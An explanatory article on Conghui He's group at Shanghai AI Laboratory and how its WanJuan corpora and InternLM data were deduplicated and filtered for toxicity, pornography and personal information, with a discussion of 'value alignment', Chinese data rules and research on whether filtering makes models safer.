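# Conghui He's work on filtering and curating open training data for language models

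## Who is Conghui He, and what does his group do?

Conghui He (He is the surname) is a computer scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. There he leads OpenDataLab, a group that collects, cleans and publishes data for training AI models. The group makes MinerU, a program that turns PDFs into text a model can learn from, and the WanJuan corpora, which are large open collections of text, images and video. It also prepares training data for InternLM, the laboratory's family of large language models.

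### Why developers filter web text

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, which describes the second generation of InternLM, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) list three phases of development: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous corpus and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to better predict each next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answer. In the later phases, which need far less data, people show the model examples of good replies and then reward the replies that human judges prefer. The model gets its broad knowledge and basic skills from pretraining, and Cai and colleagues call data quality the most crucial factor in that phase.

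Most of the text comes from the web, mainly because so much is needed. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WanJuan-CC*, cite an estimate that a model with 175 billion parameters needs about 3.7 trillion tokens of good text. Collecting that much from chosen sources, each with its own cleaning procedure, is no longer practical. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages going back to 2008, saves developers from having to crawl the web again. Web pages made up 86.46% of InternLM2's text data by volume, with English pages at roughly 68% of the total and Chinese pages at 19%. The rest was books and technical literature, which Cai and colleagues considered just as important because the documents are longer and generally better.

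No editor has gone over the pages in a web archive. Suppose the crawler saves a page about mending a bicycle tyre. One paragraph explains how to find the hole with a bowl of water, followed by an advertisement for cheap inner tubes and a reader's comment calling the writer an idiot. In training, all three count equally as text to predict, but the developer wants only the explanation. Removing the advertisement is quality filtering, and removing the insult is safety filtering. If the software can only keep or drop a whole page, the developer must either lose a good explanation or keep the insult.

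Jin and colleagues give separate reasons for the two kinds of filtering. Removing advertising, broken formatting and duplicate pages makes training more effective because they don't help the model. Toxic and pornographic pages can lead the model to produce similar output, and personal details can infringe someone's privacy.

Developers of the leading models mostly keep their training data confidential, so outsiders cannot check how they chose it. He, Jin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *WanJuan* that they were publishing their own corpus because of this secrecy and the shortage of open data.

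### From earthquake simulation to training data

Conghui He worked in supercomputing before he turned to training data for language models. In a CV from March 2024, he describes the theme of his career as large computing problems with very large volumes of data. During his doctorate at Tsinghua University (2013 to 2018), he worked on simulating earthquakes on Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, using more than ten million processor cores. His team won the 2017 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in high-performance computing. His contributions included a way of compressing data on the fly, which doubled the size of problem the machine could handle.

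He then spent about a year at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, where he started Plato, a system for computing on the network of connections between users. By his account, it cut the processing time from days to minutes. In 2019 he moved to SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, where by 2024 he was a senior director with more than 70 engineers. According to his CV, the data system he developed there extracted trillions of tokens from over 10 petabytes of raw material (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

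This background explains much about the group's approach. For example, finding near-copies among billions of pages largely means spreading the comparisons across many machines, and someone who has coordinated ten million cores is well placed to do that.

He joined Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2021. The 2024 CV lists this as a joint appointment with SenseTime, but the arrangement appears to have ended. In March 2026, OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* page listed his only current position as Young Scientist and Project Investigator at the laboratory. A third-party copy of his homepage, *About Me*, from April 2026 describes his SenseTime role in the past tense. Neither page gives the date he left.

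The group he leads is also the laboratory's Data Platform Center. According to OpenDataLab's *Data-Centric AI Research*, the group's interests now include not only cleaning web text but also generating synthetic data, interpreting scientific documents and building models that handle both images and text.

### The OpenDataLab platform

The group runs a website, also called OpenDataLab. According to the OpenDataLab project page, the laboratory launched the site at the 2022 World AI Conference as a core project of OpenXLab, a wider open-source programme.

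Researchers publish datasets in many places and in incompatible formats, so anyone who wants to combine two of them has to find both and then write code to reconcile them. *OpenDataLab* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platform addresses this problem with a common catalogue that offers search, previews, free hosting and fast downloads, through a web browser or from a program. For each dataset, the catalogue records the original source, publisher and licence, so users can check whether, say, commercial use is allowed.

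To address the format problem, the group designed a Data Set Description Language (DSDL). A DSDL file describes what each sample contains, such as an image with a box and a class name for every object in it. A separate locator specifies where the images are stored, whether on a local disk, on a cluster or in the cloud. A parser then converts the description into Python objects. The group illustrates this with PASCAL VOC2007 and COCO2017, two standard collections for training software to find objects in pictures. A developer cannot simply merge the two because their native formats differ, but with a DSDL description for each, the merge takes a few lines of code.

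By 2024, the group had put just over 100 of the more than 6,500 datasets in the catalogue into the common format. Conghui He and his colleagues state that the platform makes data preparation 30% more efficient, but they describe no experiment to support this figure.

The catalogue consists mostly of datasets that other people made, drawn from academic papers, other public platforms and individual users. It includes LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images that outside researchers assembled. A dataset's presence on the platform therefore does not mean that the group filtered it for safety. The group did build and clean WanJuan itself.

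All the published figures for the platform's size are the group's own or Conghui He's own:

| Where and when | Datasets | Volume | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV, March 2024 | over 6,600 | not given | 40,000 developers |
| Platform paper, 2024 | over 6,500 | over 80 TB | not given |
| Group's staff page, March 2026 | over 7,700 | 210 TB | over 140,000 registered users |
| Homepage copy, April 2026 | over 7,000 | not given | over 300,000 developers |

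The 300,000 users in the last row seem to be listed under the platform by mistake. OpenDataLab attributes them to MinerU, the PDF tool, and counts the platform's 140,000 registered users separately. Elsewhere on the homepage, Conghui He also connects the 300,000 developers with MinerU, so 140,000 is the safer figure for the platform. The traffic counts are even less precise, since the 2024 CV gives 40 million data retrievals in one place and nearly 20 million in another. None of these numbers measures how many people trained a model on what they downloaded.

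Conghui He writes in his CV that the China Large Model Corpus Alliance, whose member organisations pool training data, designated OpenDataLab its official open-source data platform. He does not explain there what the designation involves, or whether it gives his group any say over how other members filter their data.

### His part in the InternLM models

According to his CV, Conghui He led a team of more than 30 researchers and engineers who curated the training data for InternLM. He divides the work into collection, cleaning, standardisation and balancing. Standardisation means putting every document into one file format, so that the same software can process a patent and a news article. Balancing means deciding how much of each kind of text the model gets. Without it, the corpus would be almost entirely web pages.

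He later wrote on *About Me* that he oversees the data pipeline for InternLM and for InternVL, the laboratory's models for images and text, and that this pipeline has reduced 100 petabytes of raw data to 70 trillion high-quality tokens. One trillion tokens of the WanJuan-CC corpus take up 4.45 terabytes, so 70 trillion tokens of similar text would take up a little over 300 terabytes, or about 0.3% of the raw volume.

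The 99.7% figure shows how much processing the pipeline does, but it does not separate what the group removed for safety from what it removed for quality or to save space. Raw web archives contain page code and many copies of the same article, and data for an image model includes pictures, which take far more space than words. The figure is therefore not the share of material the group judged harmful or worthless.

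### Whose work is it?

Dozens of people build a corpus like WanJuan, so identifying what Conghui He did himself takes some care. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work. The last author and the corresponding author, who handles questions about the paper after publication, have often supervised the work. Teams apply these conventions loosely.

Conghui He is the first of nine authors on the WanJuan 1.0 paper and the first of six on the platform paper, where Dahua Lin is the corresponding author. These two papers are the strongest evidence of his direct involvement. His CV marks him as the corresponding author of the paper on WanJuan-CC, a corpus of English web text, but the paper also gives that role to Lin, Yu Qiao and Hang Yan. He is the last of 23 authors on WanJuan SiLu, which extends the series to less widely covered languages.

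*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the group's best-known paper on choosing data by quality, presents a method for combining many quality scores into one. It won a Best Theme Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Conghui He is the last author and the only corresponding author. Three other people share first authorship, including Ren Ma, who is listed as project lead.

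The InternLM2 report gives the least information about him. It lists about a hundred authors, nearly all in alphabetical order, with three senior authors at the end. His name is in the alphabetical part. His claim to have led the data work rests on his CV and the group's own pages. The claim is plausible because many people on the WanJuan papers are also listed on the report, but the author list alone does not establish it.

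The *Conghui He* entry in DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, listed 163 preprints by early 2026, thirteen of them from January and February of that year. Nobody does the detailed work for thirteen papers in two months. The group's staff page also names Bin Wang as the algorithm lead for MinerU and lists WanJuan-CC among Jiantao Qiu's projects. It seems fair to credit He with building the group and setting its direction, and to credit the design of any single filter to the team that published it. When he writes in his own name, he writes mostly about the supply of data and the tools for producing it. On his homepage, for example, he argues that data has become the real bottleneck in AI.

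The main works, in order:

- **2022:** Shanghai AI Laboratory launches the OpenDataLab platform.
- **August 2023:** WanJuan 1.0, a Chinese and English corpus of text, images and video.
- **February 2024:** WanJuan-CC, English text from Common Crawl.
- **March 2024:** the InternLM2 report, with an account of how the team prepared its pretraining data.
- **2024:** the paper on the OpenDataLab platform, and the first paper on MinerU.
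- **January 2025:** WanJuan SiLu, web text in languages with little open training data.
- **April 2025:** Meta-rater, which receives the ACL award in July.

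## How did the WanJuan corpora remove unsafe content?

Conghui He's group released three WanJuan corpora between 2023 and 2025. It removed unsafe text from all three with classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples to sort documents into classes such as toxic and not toxic. For the two later corpora, it also used fixed block lists of websites or words. The group documented WanJuan-CC far better than the other two, reporting removal rates for every stage.

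### WanJuan 1.0

The first corpus came out in August 2023. Conghui He and colleagues report that its text comprises 624 million documents, or about 1 terabyte. English web pages account for 61% of the documents and Chinese web pages for 35%. The rest are in Chinese as well, mostly laws, news and exam questions. The corpus also has 22 million documents that combine text and images, and about 1,000 videos from the Chinese broadcasters China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group.

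The team first cleaned the web text with format rules. For example, it dropped documents with fewer than three sentences and cut paragraphs containing words like "JavaScript", which tend to be left over from a page's code. It then deleted near-duplicates, documents whose similarity was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical.

The team trained separate FastText classifiers for Chinese and English to detect pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and other toxic themes. FastText classifies a document by its words and mostly ignores their order. This makes it fast enough for hundreds of millions of documents, but it misses context and can confuse a news report about a stabbing with a threat to stab someone, because the two share many words.

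Conghui He and colleagues call the filtered data "value-aligned", but they do not report how many documents the classifiers removed or how often the classifiers were right. They mention manual verification without describing it.

The team describes no safety classifier for the image-text documents. It relied on sources it considered official and therefore good, and wrote extraction rules for each site. Yet more than half of this material by volume is "self-media" news, a Chinese term for articles that individual users publish. SourcePulse's *WanJuan1.0*, a third-party summary of the project page, mentions a security upgrade and further cleaning on 20 October 2023. This suggests the first version still contained unsafe material, though the summary gives no details.

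### From web archive to WanJuan-CC

WanJuan-CC, from February 2024, is an English corpus built from 90 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013. OpenDataLab's project page, *WanJuan 2.0 (WanJuan-CC)*, describes five stages. The software extracts the readable text from each web page, uses rules to discard badly formatted text, removes near-duplicates, and then filters for safety and finally for quality.

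The team also removed duplicate pages. The same news agency story may appear on fifty newspaper sites with fifty headlines, and comparing every page with every other would take far too long. The team therefore used MinHash, which reduces each page to a short fingerprint. Cai and colleagues give the settings for InternLM2, whose data went through a very similar pipeline. There, the software cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words. A hash function turns each run into a fixed but arbitrary number, and the software keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with 128 different hash functions, so each fingerprint has 128 numbers.

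For each hash function, the chance that two pages have the same smallest number is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. So if 90 of the 128 numbers match, the overlap is about 0.7, the threshold for InternLM2. To avoid comparing every pair of fingerprints, the software first groups fingerprints that partly match and looks for duplicates only within each group. It then keeps the most recent copy.

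The effect of each stage is easiest to see by following a million pages through the pipeline at the rates the team reports:

| Stage | Removed at this stage | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text and keeping English | 47.4% | 526,000 |
| Format rules | 37.8% | 327,000 |
| Deduplication | 90.2% | 32,000 |
| Safety filtering | 14.3% | 27,500 |
| Quality filtering | about 50% | 13,700 |

The team itself reports a final share of 1.48%, or 14,800 pages. The difference comes from rounding, since a removal rate of 46% in the last stage would give the team's figure.

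Deduplication removes about 295,000 of the million pages, and safety filtering removes only about 4,600. The second figure understates how much of the web is unsafe, because earlier stages have already removed many unsafe pages for other reasons, such as being copies. The safety classifiers are slow, so running them late, on only a tenth as many pages, also saves a lot of computing.

The team notes that deduplication removed about 50% of the data for RefinedWeb, another English corpus from Common Crawl, and attributes the difference to its own stricter procedure.

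### The safety filters

Two of the four safety filters are block lists. According to the InternLM2 report by Cai and colleagues, the lists contain about 13 million domains and 36,289 words, and the WanJuan-CC team used the same ones. The word list is conservative because blocking words can exclude a large amount of good data. For example, a list that includes common words for body parts would remove pages about breast cancer. Block lists remain popular because they take little compute. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) counts them among the most widely adopted filters for pretraining data. It also warns about lost data but cites the InternLM2 report for this, so its warning is not independent evidence.

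The third filter is a toxicity classifier. The team started from BERT, a 2018 language model that developers often adapt for sorting text, and trained it further on comments from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. This was a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The comments are labeled for six kinds of toxicity, including threats, insults and obscenity. The team counted a comment as toxic if any of the six applied.

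At a cutoff of 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1, the classifier caught 88% of the toxic comments in the competition's test data (its recall), and 82% of the comments it flagged were toxic (its precision). For the corpus, the team lowered the cutoff to 0.2, which catches more toxic text but also discards more harmless text. This marked 3.9% of the deduplicated pages for removal. The team did not publish the precision at the lower cutoff or a test on web pages, which are usually much longer than comments.

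The team had to build its own training set for the fourth filter, a pornography classifier. It took 100,000 pages from sites on a public list of about 228,000 pornographic domains and 100,000 from sites not on the list. It labelled the pages with Perspective API, a Jigsaw service that scores text for toxicity, sexual content and similar traits, and treated any page scoring above 0.1 as pornographic. It then trained a second BERT model on 30,000 of the labelled pages.

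On a test set of 4,000 hand-checked pages, this classifier caught 99% of the pornography, but about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. Such errors could remove pages of sexual health advice, for instance, although the team gives no examples. For the corpus, the team again used a lower cutoff than in the test (0.2 instead of 0.3), and marked 7.3% of the pages for removal.

The four filters together removed 14.3% of the pages. The two classifiers removed at most 11.2% (3.9% plus 7.3%, if they never flagged the same page), so the block lists, though simple, must have removed at least 3.1% on their own.

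Personal information needs a different approach, because the rest of the page is usually worth keeping. The software searches for text that looks like one of eight types of personal information, including email addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers, and replaces each match with a label for its type. This probably works better for email addresses, which always contain an @ sign, than for street addresses, which have no fixed form. People's names are not among the eight types. The team does not report how much personal information it masked or missed.

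About 2.2 trillion tokens remained after the safety stage. Two more BERT classifiers, one for advertising and one for fluency, then cut this to 1 trillion. The group has publicly released 100 billion of those tokens. A copy of the project page from March 2025 still gives this figure, and the group does not appear to have released the rest.

OpenDataLab publishes each document with its toxicity and pornography scores, so users can apply a stricter cutoff without running a classifier themselves. The example on the project page, a blog post about moving house with children, has a toxicity score of 0.0017. The release omits the discarded pages, so users cannot loosen the filters or check how many of those pages were harmless.

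### Is WanJuan-CC safer than other corpora?

To find out, the team drew 100,000 random documents from WanJuan-CC and the same number from each of two other open corpora, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. It scored them all with Perspective API. Lower figures are better, and WanJuan-CC has the lowest in every row:

| Trait | RefinedWeb | RedPajama | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.48 | 4.02 | 3.45 |
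| Sexually explicit | 2.42 | 2.19 | 1.28 |
| Profanity | 2.88 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Insult | 2.39 | 2.16 | 1.83 |
| Threat | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Identity attack | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Each figure is the area under a curve. For a given threshold, say 0.5, the team calculated the percentage of documents that score above it. Plotted for all thresholds, these percentages form a falling curve. If the thresholds run from 0 to 1, the area under it is 100 times the mean score:

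100 × ∫₀¹ P(S > t) dt = 100 × E[S]

The average toxicity score of a document is 0.0345 in WanJuan-CC and 0.0448 in RefinedWeb.

The mean gives little information about the worst documents. A corpus in which every document scores 0.0345 has the same area as one in which 3.45% of documents score the maximum of 1 and the rest score 0, but the difference would matter a great deal to a developer worried about toxic output. The share of documents above a high threshold would have helped to distinguish the two cases. The team had to calculate such shares to draw the curves, but it published only the areas.

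Measured in points, WanJuan-CC's lead is largest for sexually explicit text, where its figure is 1.14 below RefinedWeb's. This result is also the least independent, because Perspective API was used both to label the pornography classifier's training data and to evaluate the filtered corpus. Any pornography that Perspective misses could pass both the filter and the test. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) avoided this problem in an experiment on filtering model output by using a separate BERT classifier as the filter and keeping Perspective for the evaluation. WanJuan-CC's general toxicity result is less affected by this problem because that classifier was trained on the competition's labels, though those also came from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective.

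The comparison also uses finished corpora, which differ in much more than their safety filters. The quality stage may account for some of the difference, for example by removing advertisements for pornographic sites. Scoring pages just before and just after the safety filters ran would have isolated their effect, but the team published no such test.

Filtering can make a corpus cleaner but less useful, so the team also trained models from scratch on WanJuan-CC and on RefinedWeb. It first trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and measured their perplexity on unseen text, where a lower score means better prediction. The WanJuan-CC model did slightly better on books (12.34 against 12.56), Wikipedia and other web text, and clearly better on simple children's stories (5.78 against 6.15).

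The team then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and tested them on six tasks. The WanJuan-CC model scored higher on four, including LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage (62.2% against 58.7%). It scored lower on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene (58.1% against 60.7%), and slightly lower on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The team doesn't explain the lower scores. With a single pair of models and no margins of error, it is hard to know how meaningful any of the differences are.

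None of this measures how toxic the text the models generate is. The team checked WanJuan-CC's quality partly by having the experimental models respond to about 600 prompts, but published no toxicity figures for the responses.

### The same filters in InternLM2

Cai and colleagues applied the same four safety filters to InternLM2's pretraining data, including books, papers and patents as well as web pages. They do not report how much the filters removed or how accurate the classifiers were.

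About 27% of that data by volume is Chinese, but the toxicity classifier was trained on English comments. Cai and colleagues mention no Chinese training data for it, so it is unclear how well it works on Chinese text. This is odd, because the group had trained separate Chinese safety classifiers for WanJuan 1.0 only months before.

### WanJuan SiLu and languages with fewer tools

The first release of SiLu (Chinese for "Silk Road"), in January 2025, contains 357 million documents, or about 313 billion tokens, in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. In *WanJuanSiLu*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compare it with three other multilingual corpora, MADLAD-400, CC100 and mC4, and find that none of the three had a safety classifier. Such tools were still scarce later that year. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual language model, covers toxicity filters for nine languages,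 but none for the five in SiLu's first release.

The SiLu team used a domain list, word lists and a classifier to remove unsafe content. It could not simply translate an English word list. Thai, for instance, has no spaces between words, so a blocked word can appear by accident where two harmless ones meet. To find listed words that caused problems, the team measured how widely each one appeared across documents and how densely within them. Language experts and content-safety specialists then reviewed the priority cases in context.

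The classifier is based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and covers pornography, gambling, drugs and violence. It does not cover insults and hate speech, which the WanJuan-CC toxicity classifier was meant to catch. Because there were few labelled examples in these languages, the team translated some from other languages and combined expert labels with machine labels.

The classifier performs well on harmless documents, with a recall of 94% and a precision of 97%. On harmful documents, its recall is only 72% and its precision 59%, though Yu and colleagues describe the classifier's performance as good.

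Reviewers who checked a sample of the corpus before filtering found safety problems in about 4.5% of documents. At that rate, 45 of every 1,000 documents are unsafe. If the classifier does as well as it did in the test, it removes 32 of them and misses 13. It also removes about 58 of the 955 harmless documents, so nearly two thirds of its deletions are mistakes. The unsafe share falls from 4.5% to about 1.4%, before counting anything the block lists catch. Losing 58 good documents in 1,000 matters little in English, where text is plentiful, but it matters more in Thai, which has only 32 billion tokens in the corpus.

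The actual losses were much larger than in this example. The last stage of the pipeline cut the data from 0.7% to 0.4% of the original volume, a loss of roughly two fifths. Yu and colleagues give one figure for safety filtering and sorting by theme together, so it is unclear which caused the loss.

They published no separate safety score for the finished corpus either. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, to judge 10,000 documents per language from each corpus on seven criteria, including safety. A document passed only if it met all seven. WanJuan SiLu had the highest average pass rate, 95.7%, followed by MADLAD-400 with 73.1%.

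In March 2025 the group added a second release with images, audio, video and example conversations. According to OpenDataLab, it also extended the series to Serbian, Hungarian and Czech. The announcement does not explain how the group screened the images and video for safety.

By then, other researchers were using large language models to judge safety. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), GPT-4 and a smaller model rate web documents on a five-level risk scale. The scale lets a developer treat a frank medical article differently from a page that encourages harm. The researchers especially wanted to avoid losing informative text.

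He's group did not take this approach with its next large web corpus, *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which contains 7.3 trillion tokens of multilingual text from Common Crawl. The paper mainly covers how to extract text from web pages more accurately. For its training experiments, the group used 2023 snapshots and filtered them for safety with lists of blocked addresses and keywords, without a toxicity or pornography classifier. The paper does not describe any safety filtering for the public release, which comes from 2025 snapshots.

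## What does "value alignment" of data mean here, and can filtering achieve it?

In the WanJuan 1.0 paper, Conghui He and colleagues define "value alignment" narrowly, as "filtering out pornography, violence, and bias".

The filters they describe cover only part of that definition. None of the safety or quality classifiers screened for bias. The team also reports no test of the values expressed in the filtered text or the values a model learns from it.

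The safety classifiers may have caught some crude prejudice, since "attacks" was one of their categories. But bias often involves no offensive language. If nearly every nurse in a corpus is a woman and nearly every engineer is a man, a model trained on it learns a stereotype, even if each page is accurate and inoffensive. A filter that judges one page at a time cannot detect this. The developer would have to count such patterns across documents and then change the mix of documents.

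Teng, Wang and Wang (2022) had already listed bias and toxicity as separate ethical challenges in *Ethics and governance of general models*. Two of the three worked at the governance research centre of the same laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The WanJuan 1.0 paper also uses "alignment" differently from most AI research. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as making the behaviour of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values. A web page has no behaviour, so it cannot be aligned in this sense. The WanJuan 1.0 paper contains no experiment on whether a model trained on the filtered pages behaves better, which is the useful question.

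### Mainstream Chinese values

The project page for WanJuan 1.0 seems to use the term more broadly. SourcePulse's summary of the page says the cleaning ensures "alignment with mainstream Chinese values" through algorithmic and manual evaluation. The English paper does not mention Chinese values. SourcePulse may have changed the laboratory's wording, and its summary does not explain which values are meant or how anyone checked for them.

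The broader usage is not unusual in China. A chapter on collecting and cleaning training data (*训练数据的采集与清洗*) in a Tsinghua University Press textbook lists compliance as one of six dimensions for assessing a dataset, and compliance there covers copyright, privacy and "correct value orientation".

Conghui He does not appear to have discussed AI safety or values publicly in any detail. His CV promotes WanJuan on its size, quality and download numbers. Neither subject comes up in the essays on *About Me* or in the titles of the interviews and reports on OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* page, so the phrase about Chinese values should not be attributed to him personally.

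### What Chinese rules require of training data

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, one day after the first release of WanJuan 1.0. They require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, equality and the rule of law. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination, including when they select training data. Under a separate article, they must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

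The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service, so publishing a corpus does not by itself make a laboratory a provider. A company that trains a public chatbot on the corpus has to comply.

The measures do not explain how to check a corpus. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, gives a procedure:

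1. Before collecting from a source, the provider assesses it and rejects it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. After collection, the provider checks the material against the same limit.
2. The provider filters the whole corpus with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
3. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
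4. Software inspects at least 10% of the corpus, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, infringements of privacy or copyright, and content that violates the core socialist values, such as incitement to subvert state power. In 2025 China turned the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November.

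Reviewers of WanJuan SiLu found safety problems in about 4.5% of documents before filtering. A source with that rate would fall under the 5% limit, but a corpus with that rate would probably fail the 96% check. The comparison is rough because the SiLu reviewers did not use the list of 31 risks.

WanJuan 1.0's keyword rules and classifiers resemble the methods in the 2024 document, but developers everywhere use such methods. Conghui He and his colleagues do not mention the Interim Measures in their paper, and the close dates alone do not show that they designed the corpus to comply with them.

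### Values also enter through the choice of sources

Developers influence a corpus before filtering it by choosing its sources. All of WanJuan 1.0's video, about 917 gigabytes, comes from China's national state broadcaster, China Media Group, and the city-owned Shanghai Media Group. Conghui He and colleagues considered this footage high quality and focused their cleaning on the other material.

Much of the footage may have little to do with politics. One of the paper's examples is a clip about the basketball player Yao Ming joining the Hall of Fame. Still, state broadcasters decide which events to cover and how to present them, and a classifier for violence or pornography would not flag a one-sided report.

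The effect is probably smaller in the text part of the corpus, where Chinese news accounts for 7 million documents, or 1.1% of the total. The image-text part has another 2 million articles from what the team calls authoritative media, about 5% of that part by volume.

The team removed the names of publishers and media sources, along with advertisements and comments, from both those articles and the articles by individual users. Removing the names makes sense for quality, since a byline adds little to the story, but it also removes a clue that a model could have used to learn which outlet a claim came from.

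### Two projects that state their values

*CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that specifying values takes much more work than filtering toxic text. To build the Chinese Values Corpus, a Beijing group unconnected to WanJuan divided the twelve core socialist values into 50 more specific ones, using earlier literature and several rounds of expert consultation. The group then collected short rules of conduct, each combining a judgement ("you should") with an action ("help others").

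Some of the rules came from two English-language collections, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. The team removed duplicates and used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B to discard rules that were incomplete, unrelated to the values or in conflict with them. This left 11% of the first collection and 34% of the second. Many of the discarded rules were duplicates or badly formed, so these figures do not measure disagreement between cultures.

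For the rest, the team used Chinese datasets, discussion sites such as Zhihu, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, and Xuexi Qiangguo, a Party study app. Qwen turned this material into rules. Forty trained annotators reviewed a sample of 36,000 rules from the combined collection and marked 1,980 as unrelated to values and 204 as contrary to the Chinese value system. The finished corpus has 257,609 rules.

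Wu and colleagues found that some rules in the English collections conflict with Chinese values on suicide, abortion and guns. Toxicity filters are of little use for removing such rules. The sentence "Adults should be free to own a gun" contains no insult, threat or obscenity, so a toxicity classifier would have no basis for removing it, whatever the developer's view on guns.

To test the corpus, the researchers compared answers based on their Chinese rules with answers based on the English collections, across six sensitive themes. Seven language models preferred the answers based on the Chinese rules in over 70.5% of cases, and five Chinese annotators did so in 87.5%. Five people are a very small sample of a country, and the researchers took their framework from a list that the state drew up and promotes, so the result is better evidence of agreement with official values than of what Chinese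 people in general believe.

The team also used the rules to generate moral dilemmas in which two values conflict. The 17 models gave differing answers to about 65% of the 10,998 dilemmas it tested. Developers who measure only toxicity would miss these differences.

*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a way to put stated values into a model by adding training data on politically or socially sensitive subjects, beginning in pretraining. One model writes difficult questions, a second answers them according to a set of principles, and a third reviews the answers. The developers used this method to train VC-LLM, a model meant to respond consistently on sensitive subjects in Chinese. Unlike the WanJuan team, they rely on adding examples of the behaviour they want.

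### Conghui He's work after pretraining

Conghui He has worked on alignment in the more usual sense, but mainly to make models accurate. His CV lists him as the corresponding author of *Beyond Hallucinations*, a 2023 paper on models that answer questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, meaning they describe things that are not in the image. A model shown a kitchen table may mention a fork because tables in its training data usually had one.

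The team had a model describe images, then used GPT-4 to find and correct the errors by comparing the descriptions with detailed human annotations. This produced pairs of descriptions, one accurate and one hallucinated. GPT-4 also rewrote both in a similar style, because the model might otherwise have learned to prefer GPT-4's style instead of the accurate content.

The training method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an image and question x, let y⁺ be the accurate answer and y⁻ the hallucinated one. The model being trained gives each answer a probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it a probability π₀. DPO minimises

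loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. The loss falls when the accurate answer becomes more likely relative to the hallucinated one.

The team tested the method on MiniGPT-4, an early open model, with questions about whether a given object appears in an image. Accuracy rose from 51% to about 86%. Half of the correct answers in this test are "yes", so the original model did little better than guessing.

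Conghui He also co-wrote *OPERA*, with eight others, which reduces hallucinations by changing how a model selects words, without retraining it. More recently, members of his group have trained language models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong, according to OpenDataLab's list of publications. All of this concerns honesty about facts and does not address which moral or political values a model should have.

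### Does filtering make models safer?

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from research on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text relevant to biological weapons removed. They used a keyword list to find suspicious documents and a classifier to check them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

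The pipeline resembles WanJuan-CC's, but the result does not carry over easily to toxicity, because a model can learn an insult from a few examples, while specialised biology is hard to reconstruct from other text. The WanJuan filters also do not target weapons knowledge, so they offer no comparable protection against it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues studied toxicity directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, also from 2025. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text at first, but their toxicity was easier to remove.

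The explanation lies in how a model represents ideas internally. At each step, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can look for a direction v in which h moves when the text is toxic, and then subtract some of it while the model is writing:

h′ = h − αv

α sets the strength of the correction. If the model has seen little toxic text, this direction overlaps with those for other ideas, so subtracting it also damages useful abilities. The direction becomes more distinct with more toxic examples. After this correction, the models trained on some toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than the model trained only on clean text.

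This is a reason to doubt that the strictest filter is always best, but not to stop filtering. Someone who uses a base model without correction would get more toxic output. Most of the pages that WanJuan-CC's toxicity classifier flagged were also probably milder than 4chan, and nobody appears to have tested whether keeping them would help a model like InternLM2.

*Safety Pretraining* reports that harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time against an ordinary model and 8.4% against one trained with a combination of safety methods. Besides filtering, these methods included rewriting harmful text into safer versions, adding examples of refusals, and marking harmful passages so that the model could learn to avoid them. A developer who uses only a filter like WanJuan's should not expect the same result.

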